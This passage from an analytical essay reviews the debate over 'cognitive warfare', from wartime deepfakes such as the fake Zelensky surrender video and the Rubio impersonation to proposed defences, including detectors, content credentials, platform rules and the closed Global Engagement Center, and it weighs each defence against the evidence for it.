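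His point about cheaper tools has the most evidence. Fakes about the Iran war came from so many accounts that fact-checkers could not keep up. But many of the posters may not have been anyone's proxies. Max Lesser, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Tuquero that some accounts in India and Pakistan seemed to be spreading false claims for money. X pays popular creators, and in March it threatened to suspend those payments for 90 days if creators posted AI-generated war videos without labelling them.

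Manipulating feeds is an older technique that doesn't require advanced AI. At a June 2020 event in the initiative's series, Georgetown graduates described how ISIS used automated tweets to take over trending hashtags in Saudi Arabia. The method was crude and easy to spot, but it reached thousands of people a day, according to the U.S. Army's *Bad Actors in the Information Space* (2020). Personalisation remains the weakest part of Boyer's case because no large campaign is known to rely on it.

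### What the Zelensky video and the Rubio calls achieved

In March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, a deepfake showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender. This was close to the danger raised in War Room of a fake commander giving orders. Hackers put the video on the website of the Ukrainian tabloid Segodnya and into a broadcast by the television channel Ukraine 24, according to the tabloid's statement in The Independent's *Facebook removes ‘deepfake’ video of Ukrainian president*.

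The hacking was more impressive than the fake video. Fortune (2022) reported that Zelensky's head sat crudely on a pale, motionless body. Ukraine's government had warned two weeks earlier that such a video might appear, according to Mimikama, an Austrian fact-checking site. Zelensky quickly dismissed it as a "childish provocation", Meta removed it from its platforms, and Ukrainian forces kept fighting.

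The attackers reached a national audience through familiar outlets but did not get the surrender they wanted. It's hard to say how much of the failure was due to the video's poor quality, which is why the 2026 study of deepfake warnings calls the incident a "near miss". John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, pointed out that Zelensky could reply quickly. A better fake might do more damage if it appeared while the real leader was out of contact.

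In 2025, someone used AI-generated voice and text to pose as Secretary of State Marco Rubio and privately contacted at least three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. The impostor tried to start conversations on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and on other channels. SOFREP's *Deepfake Season Is Here, and It’s Targeting Power* concludes that synthetic voice and text can now pass a first credibility test with senior decision-makers. That conclusion goes further than the article's evidence, which doesn't show that any of the people contacted believed the messages or gave anything away.

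The method still deserves attention because it needs to fool only one person. The FBI has warned of similar campaigns, in which impostors build rapport with officials' contacts, move the conversation to another app and then try to get into their accounts. This is closer to espionage or fraud than to the mass propaganda that Posard and Paul described. Zelensky could answer a public video, but the real Rubio can't correct a private message until someone tells him about it.

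Twomey, Ching and colleagues observed in *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?* (2023) that warnings about deepfakes had often been hypothetical, with few real cases of political harm. There are many more wartime fakes now, but still no evidence that one changed a military decision.

### A new kind of conflict or a new name?

Boyer wants military doctrine to treat the mind as a domain of warfare, alongside land, air, sea, space and cyberspace. Critics think "cognitive warfare" is mostly a new name for psychological operations, the military's long-established efforts to influence what foreign audiences think and do. One reader of the newsletter mountainrunner saw the term as a way to build support for traditional information activities, and preferred "political warfare". The blog has no settled vocabulary, and has also published Stefan Banach's argument about "non-kinetic war",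 an even broader idea.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's report on the 2026 defence authorisation act directs the Secretary of War to define cognitive warfare and explain how it relates to information warfare and psychological operations. The committee warned that confusing these terms leads to a lack of strategic clarity, according to Small Wars Journal's *Defining Cognitive Warfare* (2026).

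Bonnie Rushing, an Air Force sergeant and doctoral student, and her co-authors wrote that article as an unofficial answer. They define cognitive warfare as a sustained contest over human decision-making, and they distinguish it from psychological operations by how success would be measured. A psychological operation succeeds if it changes the audience's attitudes or behaviour, whereas a cognitive attack succeeds if the opponent decides more slowly or less well, even if nobody's opinions change. For example, an attacker might flood a military staff with conflicting reports until it hesitates. Commanders could look for the effect by tracking how long decisions take and how often people reverse them.

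This is a useful test, but the aim is not new. Soviet reflexive control also targeted decisions, and the initiative's post on the death of authenticity had described making an opponent hesitate without changing anyone's mind. Rushing and her co-authors also don't apply the test to their main examples. For Taiwan, they cite more than 45,000 fake accounts detected in 2025, up from 28,216 the year before, and over 2.3 million pieces of disinformation. Those figures measure Chinese activity, not whether it made any Taiwanese decision slower or worse.

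James Giordano has worked on NATO's studies of cognitive warfare since 2018. In *Cognitive Warfare 2026* (2026), he says those studies stressed that it was more than "PSYOPS with better tools". Jeremiah Lumbaca, a retired Green Beret who teaches irregular warfare for the Department of War, used to be similarly confident, and in late 2025 he published a case for military investment in cognitive warfare. When he later presented the idea to special operations troops and experienced psychological operations staff, they told him they had been doing versions of it for decades without AI.

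In *What Teaching Cognitive Warfare Taught Me About Cognitive Warfare* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Lumbaca writes that he still thinks cognitive warfare is a distinct concept, for two reasons. AI can produce thousands of individually tailored messages at once, which no psychological operations unit can match. Long exposure to manipulated information might also change how people think, as well as what they believe, by strengthening some connections in the brain and weakening others.

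He admits that neither claim has been tested in military operations. The second relies on clinical and behavioural research about other situations, and he calls applying it to an enemy commander speculative. Even if an attack did overwhelm a commander's judgement, the result might be dangerous, because the commander could freeze, hand over to a subordinate with different weaknesses, or escalate the war.

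The first claim is stronger, because AI has made tailored messages cheap to produce. But it describes a better tool for an old job, and showing that cognitive warfare is a new kind of conflict would take evidence for the second claim.

The argument also affects budgets. Lumbaca cites Cole Livieratos, a critic of the concept, who says the causes of an enemy's decision are too complex for anyone to trace it to a particular operation. Funding for psychological and information operations fell by 74 percent between 2009 and 2015. In Lumbaca's view, nobody could prove that the operations had succeeded, although they had not failed.

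## What defences were proposed, and how have they fared?

Speakers and writers in the Mad Scientist Initiative proposed new rules for social media companies, advance warnings, software that detects fakes, and permanent military teams to counter influence campaigns. The results so far are modest. Detectors often fail on videos from new AI models, and platforms miss much of the AI content they have promised to label. Congress ended the State Department office that presented its tools at the initiative's 2020 conference. The Army has reorganised its information forces, but mainly to influence foreign audiences rather than protect its own soldiers from fakes.

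### Rules for social media companies

Marek Posard and Christopher Paul, the RAND researchers who feared a general loss of trust, proposed four changes to social media in June 2020. The U.S. Army summarised these as reporting requirements, identity checks for users, a cost for opening an account, and wider legal liability for the companies.

Account fees and identity checks would make it harder for one person to pose as many. The main objection is that governments can afford the fees. At an invented price of $5 each, the 45,000 fake accounts that Taiwan detected in 2025 would have cost $225,000, which might deter a fraudster but not a state. Jewish Journal's *Understanding Who Is Behind Disinformation Is Key to Fighting It* reports a similar argument from a speaker, Kao, that raising costs works less well against campaigns with "deep pockets". Another speaker, West, pointed out that verified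 accounts had repeatedly spread disinformation in 2020. Identity checks would also endanger dissidents who need to post anonymously.

Wider liability would give companies a reason to remove lies, but also anything else that might get them sued. The effect would depend largely on which posts the law covered, and the Army's summary doesn't go into that.

X threatened to stop paying creators who posted unlabelled AI war videos. This could only affect people who posted to earn money from X, so it gave state propagandists no reason to stop.

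### Advance warning, exposure and media literacy

Posard and Paul favoured warning people about disinformation in advance over refuting it afterwards, because people are slow to give up the first version of a story they hear. Ukraine gave such a warning about a fake surrender video in 2022, but the video was so crude, and President Zelensky denied it so quickly, that nobody can say how much the warning helped.

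A government can give such a specific warning only if it knows or guesses what is coming. A general warning that any video might be fake is easier to issue, but it could encourage people to dismiss real footage. The January 2026 study also found that deepfakes shown with warnings still influenced people.

The two researchers also wanted to expose whole campaigns instead of correcting one falsehood at a time. This makes more sense now that AI can quickly produce many versions of a claim, because investigators who identify a network of accounts can discredit all of its posts at once. But exposing a campaign risks publicising something almost nobody had noticed, and many known AI campaigns have had very small audiences.

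Posard and Paul thought better media literacy wouldn't hurt but wouldn't be a "silver bullet". Recent evidence supports them, at least on the common advice to look for visual flaws. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed muted five-second clips to an estimated 118 student volunteers, mostly from technical universities. The volunteers recognised only 52.6% of the fakes made with recent video generators, though this was better than guessing, since they called only 24% of the real clips fake. But when one generator animated the first frame of a real video, they called its clips fake 25.2% of the time, about as often as they did real ones.

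Checking who posted a video, and whether anyone reliable has confirmed it, will stay useful for longer than looking for odd hands or stiff mouths.

### Removing bad actors from platforms

At the initiative's event on 17 June 2020, Georgetown students argued for deplatforming, which means removing people or groups from a platform. They looked at taking down whole communities, removing official pages and suspending public accounts. According to the U.S. Army, all three reduced hate speech and radical propaganda, with "minimal platform migration". The students also wanted platforms to cooperate more and to be open about their standards. They thought researchers needed internal company data to judge "soft bans", which make content harder to find without telling the user.

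The Army's summary includes no figures on migration, and the history of ISIS, the subject of the event's other panel, suggests that suspended users do migrate. After Twitter suspended hundreds of thousands of accounts in the mid-2010s, many ISIS supporters regrouped on Telegram. The suspensions could still have been worthwhile, since a stranger is less likely to come across a Telegram channel than a trending hashtag. The number of people a group can still reach is therefore a better measure of success than whether its members move.

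Deplatforming probably works best against well-known people or communities, because they lose followers when they have to start again. A state that runs fake personas can replace them, and AI has made new profiles and posts cheaper to produce.

### Software that detects fakes

On 21 July 2020, during the initiative's series of online events, Neil Johnson of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spoke about using AI to detect manipulated images and video at scale. US Army Mad Scientist's *Weaponized Information*, the archive of the events, lists the talk. GovCIO Media's *DARPA Launches New Programs to Detect Falsified Media* describes the agency's approach in its Media Forensics programme, which looked for three kinds of inconsistency:

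- **Digital:** the file itself doesn't fit together. A pasted-in face, for example, may have different compression marks from the pixels around it.
- **Physical:** the scene breaks the laws of physics, perhaps because two shadows imply two suns.
- **Semantic:** the content conflicts with other information, such as snow in a video from a city where it was sunny that day.

Separate programs looked for the evidence, and other software combined their findings into one integrity score so people could check the most suspicious items first. Matt Turek, a DARPA programme manager, compared this to spam filtering and said society would also need new policies and more scepticism.

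Such tools are weak because most detectors learn from examples. They pick up whatever separates the fakes from the real items in their training collection, which may be a trace that only one generator leaves, or even an accident of how someone assembled the collection. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites an analysis showing that detectors could do well on a large image test by picking up differences in compression and resolution. According to *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026), recent research attributes much of the field's apparent progress to shortcuts like these.

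This problem was already visible around the time of Johnson's talk. The winning programs in a public contest, the Deepfake Detection Challenge, caught just over 82% of fakes that resembled their training examples but only around 65% of those in a new collection, according to Partnership on AI's *Manipulated media detection requires more than tools*.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on material that social media users, journalists and others had flagged as suspicious during 2024. Its score is 1 when a detector rates every fake as more suspicious than every real item, and 0.5 when the detector is guessing. Freely available detectors scored 45–50% lower than they had on older tests. One audio detector's score fell from 1.00 to 0.43.

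Commercial products did better, with the best ones correctly classifying 78% of videos, 82% of images and 89% of audio clips. The audio figure may be too high, because the researchers had used commercial detectors to help label some of the clips. They estimated that trained human analysts would be right at least 90% of the time, but based this on how often the analysts agreed with each other. The analysts could also look for the original source and set aside items they couldn't decide on.

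The 2026 results are worse. Shykula and colleagues ran nine detectors on 271 real clips and 2,420 clips from seven recent video generators. The best detector scored 0.70, and one that had scored 0.94 on an older collection dropped to 0.50. All nine were trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces, so the test is weak evidence about products whose makers update them regularly.

Training on newer examples can help, but not reliably. When Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on clips from one recent generator, its average score on this test's clips rose from 0.76 to 0.82, and it scored at least 0.93 on clips from three commercial generators that weren't in its training data. Retraining it on clips from a different generator lowered the average to 0.72. Software can also find traces that people can't see. Three of the original detectors scored about 0.8 on the clips that had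 completely fooled the student volunteers.

Even a much better detector would make many mistakes if a platform ran it on everything. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 videos are fake and a detector is right 90% of the time. It would catch 90 fakes but also flag 990 real videos, so only one flagged video in twelve would be fake. Turek's idea of using scores to decide which videos people check first is therefore more realistic than removing videos automatically.

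DARPA has since tried to get its tools into wider use. Its second programme, Semantic Forensics, covered whether media was fake, where it came from and what it was for. *Synthetic Media in the Information Battlespace*, a paper on the programme's results, reports on 111 evaluation tasks and concludes that analysts need tools that explain their findings and take context into account. In 2025 DARPA gave the company Aptima a contract to turn the research into commercial products, according to Biometric Update's *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake surge*.

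### Proof of origin

A different approach is to prove that real recordings are real. Under the C2PA standard, a camera or editing program attaches a digitally signed record, called Content Credentials, of where a file came from. If someone later changes the file, the signature no longer matches. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) argued that wide adoption of Content Credentials could help stop trust in media from eroding further.

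Unlike a detector, a signature doesn't become outdated when a new video generator appears. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a Microsoft report, explains that a valid credential shows who signed a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the content is true. Taking a screenshot removes the credential, and some social media sites remove it when a user uploads the file, so viewers can infer almost nothing from a missing credential.

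Microsoft's researchers also considered invisible watermarks, which survive more kinds of editing, and digital fingerprints, which match a file against a database. They modelled 60 combinations of the methods under realistic attacks, and only 20 allowed high-confidence authentication, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) finds that C2PA meets none of its own security goals. For example, the standard doesn't require verification software to check whether the issuer has cancelled a signing certificate, so a forger could keep using a stolen key. The study attributes the failures to how the standard uses cryptography, not to the cryptography itself, so better rules could fix at least some of them.

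Platforms can use the same records to label AI content, but they do so inconsistently. In October 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them. It repeated the audit with more than 200 items in March 2026. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105, according to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. But LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's tools, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*.

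These were easy cases, because Indicator used mainstream tools and didn't try to hide anything. Such markers expose careless propagandists, including whoever used Google's tools to fake pictures of captured American soldiers in 2026, but propagandists can avoid them by choosing a tool that adds no marker.

Kallberg and Hamilton suggested that the military explore recording verified video of all service members before they deploy, as a version of proof of origin for prisoners of war. The military already stores personal details that help rescuers identify service members. With the recordings, analysts could compare a suspicious video with the real person's face, voice and movements. Kallberg and Hamilton also recommended preparing the public for faked prisoner videos and covering them in captivity training.

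The comparison could be difficult, because hunger, injury and fear change how a prisoner looks and speaks. It also wouldn't flag a forced confession if the recording was real. The archive would need strong protection, since an enemy who stole it could use it to make deepfakes of the whole force.

### The Global Engagement Center and Disinfo Cloud

The State Department's Global Engagement Center, set up in 2016, led the government's work against foreign disinformation. DARPA (2021) had a contractor assess whether the center could use Semantic Forensics. Speaking for the center on the same day as Johnson in 2020, Alexis Frisbie and Christina Nemr presented Disinfo Cloud, an online platform for finding and testing tools to counter propaganda.

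Disinfo Cloud listed companies that sold services such as fact-checking, social media monitoring and media authentication. It also published a newsletter and offered a way to test products. Its users included the Defense Department, Congress and several foreign governments, according to InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that profiles political organisations. The State Department stopped using it in 2022, and the company Blackbird.AI took it over.

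The Federalist and the Daily Wire, two conservative news outlets, and the Texas attorney general later sued the center, alleging that a company it funded was using Disinfo Cloud against the American press. The outlets said some of the tools on the platform had put them on lists of disfavoured sites and driven advertisers away, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Downfall of the Global Engagement Center and Disappearing Guardrails Against Disinformation*.

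Congress removed funding for the State Department's Global Engagement Center, and it closed on 23 December 2024, as Fox News' *State Department's 'Global Engagement Center' accused of censoring Americans shuts its doors* (2024) reported. A smaller successor office lasted until 16 April 2025, when the department put its roughly 40 employees on paid leave, according to ASIS International. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called the center "an un-American assault on free speech" in the committee's *Chairman Mast Applauds Ending of Biden-Era Censorship Program* (2025).

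In August 2026, State Department official Sarah Rogers released documents that she said proved the center had used a university-led research group to censor Americans during the 2020 election. DiResta (2026) disputes this in *The “GEC Files” Don’t Show a Censorship Operation*. DiResta helped lead the research group, so has a stake in the argument, but the records are public. The center sent the group 15 tips, 13 of which named a specific foreign state outlet or proxy. None of the tips asked for censorship, and the group ignored six of them. Platforms took no visible action on 65% of the links the group reported to them from all sources, and removed 13%.

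This is strong evidence against the claim of mass censorship in 2020. It doesn't resolve the complaint about Disinfo Cloud, which concerned lost advertising rather than deleted posts. The Trump administration settled the Daily Wire's lawsuit.

The work was evidently still needed. DiResta reports that a State Department contractor advertised on 26 August 2026 for an analyst to study foreign propaganda and map bot networks.

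### Boyer's programme and what the Army has changed

In a May 2026 post on cognitive warfare, Dorsel Boyer proposed that military doctrine treat cognition as a domain of warfare and make defending it a constant task that begins before any conflict. Permanent teams would replace temporary task forces and bring data scientists, psychologists and cultural analysts together with cyber, psychological operations and public affairs staff. The teams would have tools to detect synthetic media, manipulated algorithms and coordinated fake accounts in real time. Commanders and soldiers would train under simulated attacks aimed at them personally.

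The detection tools are the least realistic of the proposed defences, at least for video, given recent test results. Coordinated accounts are a better target because investigators can look for accounts that post the same material at the same time, without judging whether each item is fake. Training could be useful if it taught soldiers to confirm a surprising order or message through a second channel, but practice at spotting fakes by eye would soon be out of date.

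The Army has made some changes in this direction. In 2025 it deactivated its 1st Information Operations Command to make way for new Theater Information Advantage Detachments. In July 2026 eight National Guard officers completed a ten-week pilot course in psychological operations, part of a new arrangement in which regular, Guard and Reserve soldiers train together, according to Soldier Systems' *New PSYWAR Course Strengthens Guard Capabilities* (2026).

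The deactivation came before Boyer's post, so he can't take credit for it. The course is also meant to prepare officers to conduct information warfare overseas, which is different from helping American soldiers resist manipulation. Army special operations leaders want a bigger reorganisation that would create a new information warfare branch, but Soldier Systems reported, partly from hearsay, that the cyber branch refused to join and that Army leaders were unconvinced by the original plan.

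On doctrine, the definition of cognitive warfare that Congress has asked for falls well short of making cognition a domain.

Slow approval may be a bigger obstacle than doctrine. In *What Strategy Demands from Influence Practitioners* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Colonel John Wilcox and his co-authors imagine a deepfake of an allied commander committing a war crime. It gets three million views while a truthful American message waits more than 72 hours for legal review. They want staff to be free to act within limits set in advance, and they argue that officers often impose rules on themselves that no policy requires. They also say about 10% of the force's talent leaves each year.

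Faster approval would help counter fakes like the imagined one, but legal review also catches mistakes, and a false official denial could do more damage than a late one.

### The Army's own use of AI

The initiative has also published ideas for using AI to influence people. In a June 2023 post, partly reproduced in Climateer Investing's *What The U.S. Army Thinks About When It Thinks About AI* (2023), Master Sergeant Casey Kendall proposed using AI to analyse target audiences. In this analysis, Army psychological operations staff study what a group believes, which of its motives or circumstances they could exploit, how open it is to persuasion, and which media or people could reach it. If a group seems unlikely to respond to messages, planners try to change its surroundings instead.

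Kendall wanted AI to process information while people kept using their own judgement, and warned that adversaries would quickly outpace a force that didn't use AI. The case for speed is reasonable, but there is evidence that personalised messages often add little, so better audience analysis may bring smaller gains than Kendall hoped.

By April 2024, Army instructors at Fort Liberty, North Carolina, were demonstrating Ghost Machine, a tool that clones a voice from a small sample, such as an intercepted call. SOFX's *Army Special Operators Employ Deep Fakes and Drones for Information Warfare Training* (2024) lists deception in combat and training exercises among the tool's uses. A cloned voice could, for example, urge enemy troops to surrender.

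The objection to an army making deepfakes is that it weakens the trust the army is trying to defend. This applies least to training, where soldiers learn afterwards that the voice was fake. Tricking enemy troops in battle is an old practice, and the laws of war permit many ruses. The danger grows when the audience includes civilians or allies, because a fake can spread beyond its target and, if it is exposed, give others a reason to doubt what the United States says next.

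The US military has already taken that risk without deepfakes. In 2024 Reuters revealed that the military had used fake social media accounts during the pandemic to discredit China's Covid vaccine in the Philippines, an American ally.
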